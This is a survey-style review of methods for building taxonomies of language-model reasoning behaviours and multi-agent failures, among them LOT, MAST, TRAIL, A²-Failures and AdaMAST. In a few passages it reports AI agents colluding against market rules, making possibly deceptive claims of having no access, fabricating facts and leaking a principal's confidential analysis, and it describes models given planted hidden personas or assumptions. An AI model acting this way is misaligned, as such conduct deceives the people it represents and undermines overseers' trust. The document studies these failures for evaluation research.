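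The prompts also leave out the question, so GPT-4o sees only the response when it proposes criteria and when it assigns labels. It may therefore not notice when a model ignores part of a request or answers a different question. The appendix appears to illustrate this by accident. It prints a question about a four-step synthesis starting from limonene above a response that identifies an unknown compound from its spectra, probably because of an editing mistake in the paper. GPT-4o labelled the response "highly iterative clarification" without mentioning the mismatch, and it could not have detected the mismatch without the question even if a model had really answered the wrong one.

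### What the human evaluation can show

Lee and colleagues asked people whether the results made sense. Each of four annotators judged a different set of 25 responses, 100 in all, by answering four yes-or-no questions:

- Are the detailed criteria plausible?
- Do the high-level criteria sensibly summarise the detailed ones?
- Is an analysis using the four predefined habits relevant and reasonable?
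- Is an analysis using the new high-level criteria relevant and reasonable?

Annotators judged the analyses based on predefined habits reasonable in 51% of cases. The new pipeline scored 92–97% on the other three questions, but only the result for the last one is directly comparable with the 51%. No two annotators judged the same response, so the results can't show whether annotators would have agreed.

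The gap is large enough to suggest that people found the new reports more convincing, but part of it may come from how GPT-4o applied the old habits. In the physics example, GPT-4o reported backtracking because the model kept revisiting and confirming its work. That sounds more like verification, which was also on the list. An annotator who rejected this report would have been rejecting GPT-4o's use of the category, not necessarily the category itself.

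None of the four questions covers what an analysis left out. According to the paper's abstract, the evaluation found the new analyses more "comprehensive", but an analysis can be reasonable and still omit the most important thing a model did. To test completeness, annotators would have to read the response and note what the model did before checking whether the analysis included it.

The researchers offer two other kinds of evidence for their criteria. The first is that the six criteria distinguish between models more often than the four habits do. In pairwise comparisons on each benchmark, the paper marks 2 of 36 differences in the habits as statistically significant, and 31 of 53 differences in the criteria, excluding one row whose figures appear to be copied from another table. The criteria are therefore more sensitive to differences between these models, but this doesn't show that they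 give a complete account of reasoning, since average sentence length might also distinguish the models.

The second kind of evidence is that a model's results change when it follows particular strategies. The researchers took questions that a model had answered wrongly or unsafely, told it which strategies to use, and let it try again. The table shows the range of success rates across five benchmarks, two of which test safety.

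| Instruction for the second attempt | Successful retries |
|---|---|
| None | 10.1–46.7% |
| Strategies chosen at random | 12.5–46.8% |
| Best strategies for the benchmark as a whole | 14.3–64.2% |
| Strategies predicted for the particular question | 17.5–68.5% |

The criteria therefore seem to describe something that matters for success, although, as with Gandhi and colleagues' training experiments, unlisted behaviours might matter too.

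### The criteria depend on the questions

Lee and colleagues' own results on other benchmarks are the best evidence of what the six criteria leave out. When they ran the pipeline on Arena-Hard, which tests how well models follow instructions, it produced a new criterion called "user understanding". Science and mathematics questions state the task exactly, so GPT-4o was unlikely to propose such a criterion from answers to them.

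The change was larger on two safety benchmarks, XSTest and WildGuard. The pipeline produced seven criteria, of which only "idea development" was among the original six. The new ones included "safety precedence" (preventive or risk-engaging) and "content handling" (censorship or open discussion). The original taxonomy covered 100% of its own sample by construction, but it had no category for whether a model refuses to discuss something.

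Changing the models made less difference. The researchers repeated the analysis with two Qwen2.5 models that do not produce long reasoning traces. On the problem-solving benchmarks, five of the six criteria kept their names, though the two sides of one of them, "verification focus", changed. "Decision strategy" replaced the sixth, "clarification approach". The researchers concluded that the benchmark influences the criteria more than the model does. However, the models were closely related, since the three reasoning models that the paper counts as separate families are all further-trained versions of Qwen2.5-32B. Unrelated models might have produced a larger change.

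Within the problem-solving benchmarks, models also tended to use similar strategies on similar questions. The similarity between two questions accounted for about 40% of the variation in how similar the strategies were. Adding thousands of questions like those already included may therefore reveal few new strategies.

The later *ReasonOps* (Lee, Queen and Zou, 2026) analysed 44,662 traces from 12 models on eight benchmarks. It clustered the three-word openings of sentences, such as "wait let me" and "so the answer", and found seven kinds of move, including backtracking and hypothesising. All seven occurred in every model and on every benchmark, which seems at first to contradict the finding that criteria depend on the benchmark.

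This universality is partly a product of the method. The program accepts an opening only if it occurs in at least 100 traces and at least three datasets, and only if all three words are among the 2,000 most common in the collection. These filters keep out chemistry terms and programming keywords, as intended. They also remove openings peculiar to one kind of task, so a behaviour that models signal only in legal questions could not form a category. *Where Larger Models Excel* has a milder bias of the same kind, since it instructs its annotator model to strip all subject-specific context from each category.

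### Answer format and subject

Lee and colleagues also studied where these reasoning styles come from, and their result matters for choosing a sample. They trained 7-billion-parameter models by reinforcement learning on 100,000 examples at a time. To test the effect of format, they used the same mathematics problems in two versions, one free-form and one multiple-choice with five options. To test the effect of subject, they compared mathematics with general knowledge, both in multiple-choice format.

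Training format had a much larger effect. On MATH-500, GPT-4o labelled as bottom-up 84.1% of responses from the model trained on multiple-choice problems and 13.1% of those from the model trained on free-form problems. On Arena-Hard, the free-form model wrote "wait" 8.76 times per answer, compared with 1.89 for the multiple-choice model.

The figures for subject need more caution. In the paper's table, the mathematics-trained model has identical results on MMLU-Redux and MATH-500 for all six criteria, and the effect sizes for MATH-500 repeat those from an unrelated comparison. These are presumably copying errors. The GPQA-Diamond rows don't contain these duplicates, and their largest difference between subjects is 4.0 percentage points, compared with 24.7 between formats. It is therefore plausible that format has a larger effect than subject, though the exact size of the difference is uncertain.

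The labels also conflict with how the researchers interpret the responses. The researchers describe the multiple-choice model as exploring several paths early on and the free-form model as following a single path. Yet on all three benchmarks, GPT-4o labelled idea development "parallel" more often for the free-form model than for the multiple-choice model (51.7% against 27.0% on GPQA-Diamond). Either the researchers' description does not hold beyond the responses it was based on, or "parallel" means something different in the rubric. The human evaluation was unlikely to catch this, because annotators judged whether individual reports were reasonable.

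A sample of questions that covers physics, history and algebra may still produce a narrow range of reasoning styles if every question is multiple-choice. The six criteria came from responses to 3,698 questions, all but 500 of them multiple-choice. Lee and colleagues varied the format in training rather than in testing, so their experiment does not directly show that free-form questions would have produced different criteria. It does give a good reason to include more free-form questions in a sample, along with models trained in different ways.

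### Grouping activations instead of descriptions

A taxonomy built from written descriptions can contain only what the annotator model notices and puts into words. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) instead grouped activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. They used nine reasoning models and prompts from MMLU-Pro, a test covering many subjects. The training data contained 430,122 sentences of reasoning from 12,102 prompts. For each sentence, they averaged the activations over its words.

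They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that learns to rebuild each set of activations from a few components. It has a limited number of components and can use only three for any sentence, which forces it to learn patterns that recur across many sentences. Such networks often have thousands of components, but Venhoff and colleagues allowed between 5 and 50 because they wanted each to represent a broad type of reasoning step.

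A language model still names the categories. For each component, o4-mini reads the 100 sentences that activate it most strongly and 100 random sentences from the same group, then writes a title and description. The researchers argue that this does not bring back preconceived categories, because the autoencoder has already formed the groups. But the name determines how people understand a group. In one test, a person named 15 groups without seeing the model's names; eight names matched, six matched partly and one did not. The person tended to describe the subject, as in "calculate physical properties", where the model wrote "applying known formulas". A group may reflect a topic as much as a behaviour, but o4-mini is prompted to describe a reasoning function in either case.

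Venhoff and colleagues chose the number of categories by averaging three scores between 0 and 1, each based on the judgements of another model, GPT-4.1-mini.

- Completeness is how well sentences fit their assigned categories. The judge rates each sentence from 0 to 10, and the researchers average the ratings and rescale them.
- Independence is the share of category pairs that are sufficiently different. The judge rates the similarity of each pair from 0 to 10, and a pair counts as different if it scores below 5. Fifteen categories form 105 pairs, so if 84 pairs pass, independence is 0.8.
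- Consistency is how accurately the judge can tell a category's sentences from others, using only the title and description.

The combined score rose with the number of categories but levelled off at around 10 to 20 categories for the models as a group. The final taxonomies each have 5 to 15 categories.

This completeness score improves on forced A-or-B labels because a sentence that fits badly can receive a low rating. It still falls well short of the researchers' stated aim of covering the full range of reasoning steps a model can use. The score is an average, so rare behaviours barely affect it. If one sentence in a thousand shows a behaviour with no suitable category, and the judge rates those sentences 0 instead of 10, completeness falls by only 0.001. The judges are also imperfect. Their agreement with human annotators on the three scores was between 0.45 and 0.52, although it was much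 higher for clearly defined categories.

The score also does not cover reasoning that MMLU-Pro does not elicit. The researchers acknowledge that their taxonomies lean towards mathematics. One of the ten categories for the smallest model is "legal findings and conclusions", which probably exists because MMLU-Pro includes law questions. The groups were stable when the researchers retrained one autoencoder from five random starting points, with 93.3% of components matching on average. But each run used the same sentences, so the test shows only that the method is repeatable on that material.

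A further experiment tested whether the categories could account for reasoning models' advantage over their base models (the versions before reasoning training). As the base model worked on mathematics problems, the researchers added a direction for the relevant category to its activations at selected points. This closed about 76% of the accuracy gap on average for models trained by reinforcement learning, but only 11% for models trained to imitate another model's reasoning. Venhoff and colleagues think that imitation teaches steps the base model did not know, though they accept that their technique may work less well for those models. The taxonomies had received similar quality scores in both groups, so the difference could not be predicted from those scores.

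*Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar method, RISE, to a small model's answers to 500 mathematics problems. Its autoencoder had 2,048 components and needed no labels. To interpret the components, however, the researchers had GPT-5 sort reasoning steps into reflection, backtracking and "other", which left any further behaviours unnamed. They also found components linked to confidence, and strengthening these cut the average number of reflection steps on a set of competition problems from 90.5 to 33.8. But the researchers had decided beforehand to look for confidence, so the discovery was only partly bottom-up.

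Activations may also reflect wording more than reasoning. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested components that respond more strongly to reasoning text than to ordinary text. They inserted a few of the words or phrases most associated with each component into ordinary web text. This activated 45–90% of the components, depending on the model, layer and dataset. The researchers then used a language model to examine 248 of the rest and classified none as genuine detectors of reasoning, because the model found text without reasoning that activated them and paraphrased reasoning that did not.

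Ma and colleagues give a mathematical argument for why this happens. Suppose that reconsidering a step usually comes with the word "wait" but otherwise takes a different form each time. Training penalizes a sparse autoencoder for using components, so it does better to keep the one for "wait" and drop the many small ones that represent the rest. A component named "backtracking" might then fail to activate when a model changes course without saying so.

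Their results apply to single components that other researchers would have selected by comparing two kinds of text, mostly from autoencoders with 16,384 components or more. The results do not rule out that a model represents reasoning across many components, and they do not directly cover the small autoencoders that Venhoff and colleagues used. It would be worth running the same check on those autoencoders by inserting typical phrases into unrelated text and paraphrasing the sentences that define each category.

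## Reasoning differences found by comparing two models: the LLM-proposed Open Taxonomy

*Your thoughts tell who you are* uses a method called the LLM-proposed Open Taxonomy (LOT), in which an annotator model reads two reasoning models' traces for the same question and describes how they differ. The annotator in the CoT Encyclopedia read one response at a time. LOT keeps adding categories until a simple classifier can use them to identify which model wrote a trace. This test is more objective than asking people whether an analysis looks reasonable, but a taxonomy can pass it and still omit most of what the models do.

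### How a wrong guess leads to a new category

LOT starts with an empty taxonomy and builds it in a loop.

1. The annotator model reads one trace from each model and names features that distinguish them, with a definition and an example for each.
2. The annotator looks for those features in 40 further pairs of traces, which turns each trace into a row of numbers.
3. The program fits a logistic regression classifier to these numbers. The classifier gives each feature a weight and uses the weighted sum to estimate which model wrote a trace.
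4. The classifier guesses who wrote the traces in a new pair. If it guesses correctly, the program tries another pair. If it is wrong, the annotator sees the two traces with the correct labels and proposes features that the taxonomy lacks. The program adds them and returns to step 2.

The loop ends after 20 consecutive iterations without a change to the taxonomy, or when the program has used twice as many samples as the training set contains.

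The researchers tried two ways of encoding a trace. The presence encoding records 1 if a feature occurs and 0 if it doesn't. For the frequency encoding, the annotator labels the trace sentence by sentence, and the program counts how often each feature occurs. In either case the classifier estimates the probability that model A wrote the trace from the feature values *x*, their weights *w* and a constant *b*:

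P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …))

Suppose the only feature is "checks the answer's format", which occurs seven times in A's trace and three times in B's. Under the frequency encoding, a classifier with a weight of 0.8 and a constant of −4 gives A's trace a 0.83 probability of coming from A and B's trace 0.17, so it gets both right. The presence encoding records 1 for both traces, so the classifier can't separate them.

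The researchers gave the models codenames, such as "Omelet" for Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus, so that the annotator could not rely on prior knowledge of them. But the prompts for proposing features include Gandhi and colleagues' four habits as examples, with an instruction not to be limited to them. Some overlap between LOT's categories and those habits is therefore unsurprising.

### How well the categories identify models

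The study covers 12 open models and 24,444 traces from five datasets: two on mathematics, one on science and two on code understanding. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct did all the annotation. Each taxonomy describes one pair of models on one dataset, so LOT doesn't produce a single list of reasoning behaviours. Nine of the 12 models derive from Qwen models, which limits their variety.

LOT was 80–100% accurate at identifying which of two models wrote a reasoning trace when the models differed substantially in size, base model or specialism. Guessing would give 50%. For Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-32B, the smallest and largest models in one family, accuracy was 80–93% across the datasets. Accuracy was lower for models closer in size.

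In the comparisons of model sizes, LOT was on average 11.7% more accurate than a classifier that used the four fixed habits. The exception was the mathematics problems in MATH-500, where the fixed habits did about as well as LOT at distinguishing the 4-, 8- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 models from the largest one.

A second set of results helps to show where the advantage comes from. The researchers compared AceReason-Nemotron-14B, a model trained for mathematics and code, with five other models on all five datasets. Averaging the paper's 25 results for each method gives the following accuracies:

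| Categories | Presence encoding | Frequency encoding |
|---|---|---|
| Four fixed habits | 59.5% | 76.8% |
| LOT | 71.6% | 85.4% |

LOT did better than the four habits with either encoding, but the choice of encoding mattered more than the choice of list. The four habits, counted sentence by sentence, identified models more accurately than LOT's features did when the annotator only marked them present or absent. LOT also uses more features, about 18 per run in one experiment, so some of its advantage may come from the length of its list rather than the quality of its categories.

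### Habits that were not on the older list

LOT found behaviours that researchers would have been unlikely to list in advance. On chemistry questions, the annotator reported that Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B "visualize" molecules, although both models work only with text. In the traces, the models take a compound's systematic name and write out its structural formula, which makes the bonds between atoms explicit. "Writes out the structural formula" would be a more accurate name, because "visualize" suggests a process that nobody observed.

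This habit was more common in the larger model but was associated with wrong answers. In Qwen3-32B's traces, the odds of a correct answer (correct answers divided by wrong ones) were 0.43 times as high with the habit as without it. The researchers point out that plain text is poorly suited to complex structures such as rings. Questions that call for a structural formula may also be harder.

Seed-Coder-8B-Reasoning, whose developers had trained its reasoning only on coding tasks, showed another unexpected habit. On 20% of the MATH-500 problems, it wrote a Python function and worked through its execution by hand. The annotator applied the same category to 2% of Qwen3-8B's traces, but for rather different behaviour. In those cases, the question already contained code for drawing a diagram, and Qwen3-8B only read it.

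When predicting the output of short programs, Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus repeatedly checked that its answer was in the required format. AceReason did so much less, though both models got about 84% of the answers right. The researchers suggest that this checking comes from training in which a grading program can reward a correct answer only if it can extract the answer from the text.

The researchers also tested whether such differences affect accuracy. They had smaller Qwen3 models summarise their own reasoning on graduate-level science questions, add the kinds of steps associated with correct answers, remove the kinds associated with wrong ones, and expand the result into a new trace. Accuracy rose by 3.3–5.7% for three of the four models. The fourth, Qwen3-1.7B, was less accurate than with its original reasoning because summarising hurt its performance, but it still did better with edited traces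 than with traces that were summarised and expanded without edits. Some of LOT's categories therefore seem to affect accuracy, but the experiment can't show which ones because the edits changed several behaviours at once.

### Why identifying a model requires so few categories

A classifier needs only enough information to tell two models apart. Suppose model A always restates the question, estimates the answer, checks units, writes code and ends with a summary, while model B does none of these. If the annotator names only "checks units" after reading the first pair, that feature alone identifies which model wrote every later trace. The classifier makes no mistakes, so the program never prompts the annotator for another feature. After 20 iterations without a change, the search stops, having found only one of the five differences.

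In practice the annotator can name several features at once, but the search can still end after finding only some of the consistent differences. *Your thoughts tell who you are* acknowledges this and does not guarantee a complete set.

LOT also misses behaviour that the models share, which is a larger omission. The annotator is told to propose features that separate the two traces, so it has no reason to propose a habit that appears equally in both. If both models invent a source in every answer, LOT will not create a category for invented sources.

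A habit that both models share can still enter the taxonomy by chance if it occurs only some of the time. If each model shows it with probability *p*, independently of the other, the probability that it appears in exactly one of two traces is 2p(1 − p). This is 50% for a habit that occurs in half of all traces, but only 9.5% for one that occurs in 95% of them. LOT is therefore least likely to propose the most universal behaviours. It could easily miss the seven kinds of move that Lee and colleagues found in all 12 models in *ReasonOps*, unless one model made a particular move much more often than the other.

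Statisticians make a related distinction when choosing variables. In *The All Relevant Feature Selection using Random Forest*, Kursa and Rudnicki (2011) contrast the "minimal optimal" problem of finding a small set of variables that predicts as well as possible with the "all relevant" problem of finding every variable that carries information about the answer. In their example, a few genes may be enough for a diagnostic test for cancer, but a biologist who wants to understand the disease also needs the others, including those that duplicate information already in the test.

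LOT is closer to the first problem, although it doesn't remove redundant categories, so its lists are not minimal. Solving the second problem would recover all five differences in the example above. It would still leave out shared behaviour, because a habit equally common in both models doesn't help identify which one wrote a trace. A taxonomy meant to cover what models do needs a source of categories other than comparing models.

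The instructions for the frequency encoding already tell the annotator to mark a sentence "Not in Taxonomy" if no category describes it. The share of sentences without that mark would roughly measure how much of the sample the taxonomy covers. LOT looks for new categories only when the classifier guesses wrong, but researchers could also look for them in the marked sentences, even when the classifier is doing well.

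### Evidence from other comparisons of models

*VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024), an earlier system, also had a language model propose differences between two models and used misclassified examples to find more. In one test, it compared image captions by GPT-4V and Gemini-1.5-Flash. Ten categories, such as poetic language and attention to mood, were enough to identify a caption's author with 99% accuracy. The researchers had left out the images to save money, so the system could not detect captions that described things not in the picture.

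Experiments with planted differences test the method more directly, because the researchers know what it should find. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) gave one copy of a model a hidden instruction to adopt a persona and left the other copy alone. They did this four times for each of 36 personas. For each of 35 groups of prompts on other subjects, a language model described how the two copies differed. A second model then tried to use the description to tell their responses apart on new prompts.

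In every run, at least one description named the persona, which is strong evidence that comparison can find differences. But nearly all the descriptions passed the statistical test, and only about 65% of the prompt groups produced one that named the persona. The other descriptions mostly covered related, less specific traits. These still had an average AUC of 0.90, compared with 0.96 for the descriptions that named the persona. AUC here is the probability that a response from one copy scores higher than a response from the other, so 0.5 is chance. A description can therefore separate two models very well without identifying the main difference between them.

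Comparing two models can also miss a planted difference completely. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) examined a model trained to assume that its user is female. They used two methods to compare its answers with the original model's on 1,000 prompts from real conversations. One method clustered written descriptions of differences, and the other compared activations in a separate model that read the answers. Both methods missed the assumption. They did report that the trained model gave shorter, less detailed answers, which was true but only a side effect of the training.

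Kempf and colleagues looked into the failure and found that few of the prompts could have brought out the assumption, and that none of the answers to those prompts stated it. They note that their scores apply only to differences a method has found and can't show whether it missed any. LOT's accuracy has the same limit. Its traces come from mathematics, science and code questions, which are unlikely to bring out a model's assumptions about a user.

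### Five runs with one annotator

Since LOT relies on a language model's suggestions, two runs on the same traces can produce different taxonomies. To see how much they vary, the researchers ran it five times with different random seeds. They used one pair of models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus, and one of the two coding datasets. The runs produced 93 features in total, which a clustering program grouped into 17 themes. Chen, Mao and colleagues, in *Their thoughts tell who they are*, a web page about the project, give the number of runs in which each theme appeared:

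| Runs that found the theme | Number of themes |
|---|---|
| Four or five | 11 |
| Three | 3 |
| Two | 2 |
| One | 1 |

The first features differed considerably between runs, but later updates brought the lists closer together. The researchers conclude that LOT is stable if it runs long enough, which seems fair for the main themes.

On average, a single run of LOT found between 68% and 81% of the 17 themes. The exact figure depends on how many of the 11 most common themes appeared in all five runs. Yet accuracy was similar in every run, averaging 97.2% with a standard deviation of 2.1 percentage points. A developer who ran LOT once would probably have missed several themes that other runs found, and would have had little reason to suspect this from the accuracy. Combining the lists from several runs would be an easy way to find more themes.

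Llama-3.3-70B was the annotator in all five runs, so more runs would not reveal what it consistently misses. *Your thoughts tell who you are* describes the annotator's effect on LOT as "underexplored", but a study of other material suggests that it could be large. Tamme and colleagues had eight models apply the same codebook to workplace interviews. Repeated runs of one model agreed with each other at an average alpha of 0.78 to 0.91, depending on the model, while agreement between different models was only about 0.69. The categories were fixed, so these figures don't include differences in which categories the models would propose.

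An LLM annotator may fail to propose an important category, as happened in VibeCheck. Dunlap and colleagues used GPT-4o to propose differences between answers written by people and by ChatGPT, then compared these with a list that human annotators had drawn up in an earlier study. GPT-4o found most of the differences on the list, including ChatGPT's formal tone and longer answers, but missed that ChatGPT may fabricate facts. Dunlap and colleagues think it probably missed this because the proposer was itself a GPT model, and fabrication is a weakness of GPT models.

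## Failures of agent systems: from the hand-coded MAST to AdaMAST

An annotator model may overlook failures that it is prone to itself, and an obvious remedy is to have people read the traces. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) did this for multi-agent systems in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* Their taxonomy, MAST, has become a standard baseline, so the evidence about what it leaves out is unusually good. Some of the same researchers later built AdaMAST, which replaces the single list with a new taxonomy for each system.

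### How experts built MAST

A multi-agent system divides a task among agents with different instructions and tools. ChatDev, for example, imitates a software company, with agents in roles such as CEO, programmer and tester. Cemri and colleagues collected 150 traces of five differently structured systems working on programming and mathematics. Following grounded theory, six experts labelled the failures they saw, compared them across systems, and stopped when further traces showed no new kinds of failure.

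The traces averaged over 15,000 lines each, and each expert spent over 20 hours on them. Even if the experts had divided the traces with no overlap, 20 hours each would have allowed about 50 minutes per trace, or 300 lines a minute. They can't have read every line closely, so they may have missed failures visible in only a few lines.

Three of the experts then tested the draft categories. In each of three rounds, they labelled five traces independently, discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions. They also added, merged and removed categories. They ended up with 14 failure modes in three groups. The percentages below add up to 100, so they are shares of the failure labels in the final dataset, not of the traces.

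| Group | Failure modes and their share of labels |
|---|---|
| System design | Repeating steps (15.7%), not recognising when to stop (12.4%), disobeying the task specification (11.8%), losing the conversation history (2.8%), disobeying the assigned role (1.5%) |
| Misalignment between agents | Acting against one's own reasoning (13.2%), drifting from the task (7.4%), not asking for clarification (6.8%), restarting the conversation (2.2%), ignoring another agent's input (1.9%), withholding information (0.85%) |
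| Verification | Checking incorrectly (9.1%), checking too little or not at all (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

In one trace, an agent running a phone service didn't tell its supervisor what format the username needed, and the supervisor repeatedly failed to log in. The experts labelled this withholding information. In another, ChatDev's reviewers checked that a chess program compiled but not that it followed the rules of chess, which is an example of incomplete checking.

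The researchers concentrated on failures that better system design could reduce. They accept that other failures, such as hallucination, come from the underlying model, and MAST has no category for invented facts. They also left out commercial systems such as Manus because they couldn't obtain full traces. They do not claim that MAST's list of failures is exhaustive.

The list works reasonably well for its intended purpose. In ChatDev, one agent sometimes ended a discussion without the CEO agent's agreement, which MAST classes as disobeying a role. When the researchers gave the CEO the final say, ChatDev's success rate rose by 9.4%. When they separately added a check of the program against the overall goal, it rose by 15.6%.

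### Agreement between people and with the annotator model

The latest version of the paper gives four main agreement figures:

| Annotators | Material | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Three experts, final rounds | Traces from the five original systems | 0.88 |
| Experts with the finished definitions | Traces from two further systems | 0.79 |
| OpenAI's o1 and experts, with examples in the prompt | Held-out expert labels | 0.77 |
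| OpenAI's o1 and experts, without examples | Held-out expert labels | 0.58 |

The experts who scored 0.88 for agreement had spent about ten hours resolving disagreements with each other, and they labelled traces from the collection they had used to build the categories. The 0.79 is a better test because the systems were new and the definitions were fixed, but it seems to rest on only six traces. The experts labelled 21 traces in all their agreement studies, and the first three rounds used 15.

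The agreement of 0.79 shows only that experts can apply MAST's categories to other systems, not that the categories cover the failures there. Cemri and colleagues nonetheless take it as evidence that MAST captures those failures without modification.

Accuracy is a poor guide to o1's performance because most of the 14 modes are absent from any one trace. Without examples, o1 was 89% accurate, but its kappa was only 0.58. With examples, accuracy rose to 94%, and o1 found 77% of the failures the experts had marked.

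The researchers then used o1 to label 1,642 traces from seven systems. If o1 performed as well on these traces as it had earlier, it missed roughly a quarter of the failures that experts would have marked. The researchers also found correlations of up to 0.63 between failure modes with similar symptoms, and warned that an annotator model may confuse them.

The percentages in the table of failure modes also depend on the mix of systems. Three of the seven systems (ChatDev, MetaGPT and AG2) supplied more than three-quarters of the traces. The published dataset, *MAD*, records only whether each mode occurs in a trace, not how often.

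### Failures outside MAST

Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) objected in *TRAIL* that MAST covers only reasoning and coordination. Their own hand-made taxonomy has 20 categories in three areas: reasoning, planning and coordination, and system execution. The last area includes faults in the surrounding software, such as a missing password or an online service that refuses further requests. Engineers need to know about these faults even when the agent didn't cause them. Four experts used the taxonomy to label 841 errors in 148 traces of agents searching for information or repairing software.

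*Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (October 2026) sorts failures reported in published research and on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, into 65 types. About 63% of the GitHub failures and 67% of those from the literature belong to types with no counterpart in MAST. All 14 MAST modes have a counterpart among the 65 types, though MAST makes finer distinctions about coordination between agents.

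These percentages are uncertain because they depend on how strictly somebody matches the categories. The researchers also examined 50 of the GitHub failures individually and judged that MAST could not express 39 of them, while the comparison of types had put the number at 33. The two methods agreed on 36 of the 50, a kappa of only about 0.32. Many of the GitHub failures also arose while people were building or maintaining a system, so they would not appear in the traces used to build MAST.

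Some of MAST's categories have to be redefined for other settings. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) adapts MAST to single agents that operate a computer through its screen. It keeps "disobeying the task specification" but drops "disobeying the assigned role", since a single agent has no other agent's role to confuse with its own. It redefines failures of communication between agents as failures to carry information from one step to the next. It also adds a main category for failures to identify the right item on the screen, which MAST doesn't explicitly mention.

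### Agents that work for different people

The agents in MAST's systems work for the same user. In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) studied agents that represent different people or organisations. For example, a buyer's agent might negotiate with a seller's agent, each with information the other can't see. They examined more than 2,500 runs across 488 scenarios, including legal work, security incidents and contract negotiations.

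The researchers built their taxonomy, A²-Failures, in three passes. Software first tagged events such as contacting another agent or filing a document. They then grouped and refined the tags using grounded theory. Finally, they checked the agents' important claims against the recorded state of each agent's computer, because a statement such as "I have no access" may be true, mistaken or deceptive. The finished taxonomy has 20 failure modes.

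The paper also matches each failure mode to the nearest one in MAST and gives the relation one of four labels. "Shared" modes occur in both settings, "sharper" modes become more acute when agents have separate principals, "reframed" modes change meaning, and "native" modes have no MAST equivalent.

| Relation | Modes | Example in A²-Failures | Nearest MAST mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 5 | Filing the work before another agent has replied | Stopping too early |
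| Sharper | 6 | Never contacting an agent that holds material the task needs | Not asking for clarification |
| Reframed | 2 | Disclosing what the principal would keep private | Withholding information |
| Native | 7 | Colluding with other buyers against the rules of a market | None |

The reframed modes are the clearest evidence that a longer version of MAST would not be enough. Withholding information is usually a failure in a cooperative team, but it may be part of a negotiator's job. In one dispute, two agents agreed on $24,000 in credits for poor service, and the outcome passed all ten checks, but the vendor's agent had revealed a confidential analysis of what caused one of the problems. Under MAST's definition, a failure is a run that doesn't achieve its task, so this run would have counted as a success.

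Other native modes include declaring a document unavailable when another agent has it, and filing a record that contradicts the other party's. Agents also failed to discover their own capabilities. One could reach the web through its command line but reported having no access after its browser tool rejected two requests. This failure may not require separate principals, since a single agent could make the same mistake. "Native" therefore seems to include some failures that MAST's builders could have found but didn't.

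Shekkizhar and colleagues name three MAST modes with no counterpart in their own taxonomy: repeating steps, losing the conversation history and restarting the conversation. They argue that these require a shared process and don't arise when each agent keeps its own record. This is doubtful for repeated steps, MAST's most common mode, because the paper itself describes agents that kept asking the same colleagues for unavailable material and teams that fell into endless loops of questions. It classifies these as failures to use other agents' replies. The mapping also omits "drifting from the task" and "not recognising when to stop", without explanation.

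The new categories also depend on the scenarios. Models colluded only when their instructions encouraged it, so the researchers would not have seen collusion with ordinary instructions alone. They also acknowledge that their automated tagging may have missed other failures.

### A new taxonomy for each system

Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues (2026) argue in *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* that extending MAST would not close all its gaps, because no list written in advance can anticipate failures tied to a particular role or subject. A programming agent might choose the best-looking option at each step when the problem requires comparing whole sequences of choices. An agent answering physics questions might get a result that violates a physical law even though its arithmetic is consistent. AdaMAST therefore builds its categories from the traces of one system.

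The researchers fixed only three broad axes, based on what a developer would have to change.

- System-level failures call for changes to the software that runs the agents. A common example is an agent that keeps looping.
- Role-specific failures call for changes to one agent's job, such as when a coordinator combines conflicting answers badly.
- Domain-specific failures call for more knowledge of the task. On mathematics problems, these include counting the same combination twice.

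A language model fills in the axes as follows.

1. It reads a sample of traces to identify the subject, the agents' roles and how the agents are connected. A simpler program looks for signs such as refusals, loops and tool errors.
2. It proposes categories for each axis separately, in two passes.
3. It merges duplicates, checks that each category is on the right axis, and looks for gaps. In 203 recorded runs, the median number of categories fell from 24 to 20 during this stage, although 15 of the lists grew.
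4. Four annotator models label five traces that the earlier steps did not use. They first look for errors independently and keep those that at least two of them found. They then assign each error to an axis and a category, and discuss their disagreements.
5. The program accepts the taxonomy if the average kappa between pairs of annotators is at least 0.75 and coverage is at least 0.70. Otherwise it merges, adds or relabels categories and tries again on five more traces, for up to five rounds.

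Developers can repeat the revision step if the system changes. In a long experiment on competition mathematics, for example, the taxonomy began with 36 categories and ended with 16.

The method is only partly bottom-up. Role-specific categories come only from the traces, but the model proposes system-level and domain-specific categories from general expectations before it examines individual traces for evidence. It then keeps only those that the traces support, though it may be less likely to propose failures outside those expectations.

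The acceptance test improves on relying on agreement alone, because it sets a minimum for coverage and can prompt new categories for uncovered errors. But it is not very demanding. The kappa of 0.75 applies to the broad failure areas, so a taxonomy could pass even if annotators disagree about the categories within them. Coverage appears to be the share of agreed errors that receive a category, so nearly a third could remain without one. An error doesn't count unless at least two annotators notice it. The program also stops at the first success, which gives a borderline taxonomy up to five chances to pass on a handful of traces.

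Cemri and colleagues say that the test certifies consistent use of the categories, not their correctness. They check correctness separately, against human labels.

### Agreement with experts on TRAIL

For this check, the researchers used 117 of the TRAIL traces and built an AdaMAST taxonomy of 29 categories without looking at the experts' labels. The same four annotator models then labelled the traces twice with the same prompts, once with AdaMAST's categories and once with TRAIL's hand-made ones. Kappa with the experts was 0.682 for AdaMAST's categories and 0.516 for TRAIL's, even though the experts had used TRAIL's categories, which should have given those an advantage.

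The figures measure agreement on only three broad areas: reasoning, planning and system execution. For TRAIL's 20 individual categories, kappa was about 0.34, so two annotators could agree that an agent made a reasoning error but disagree about which type.

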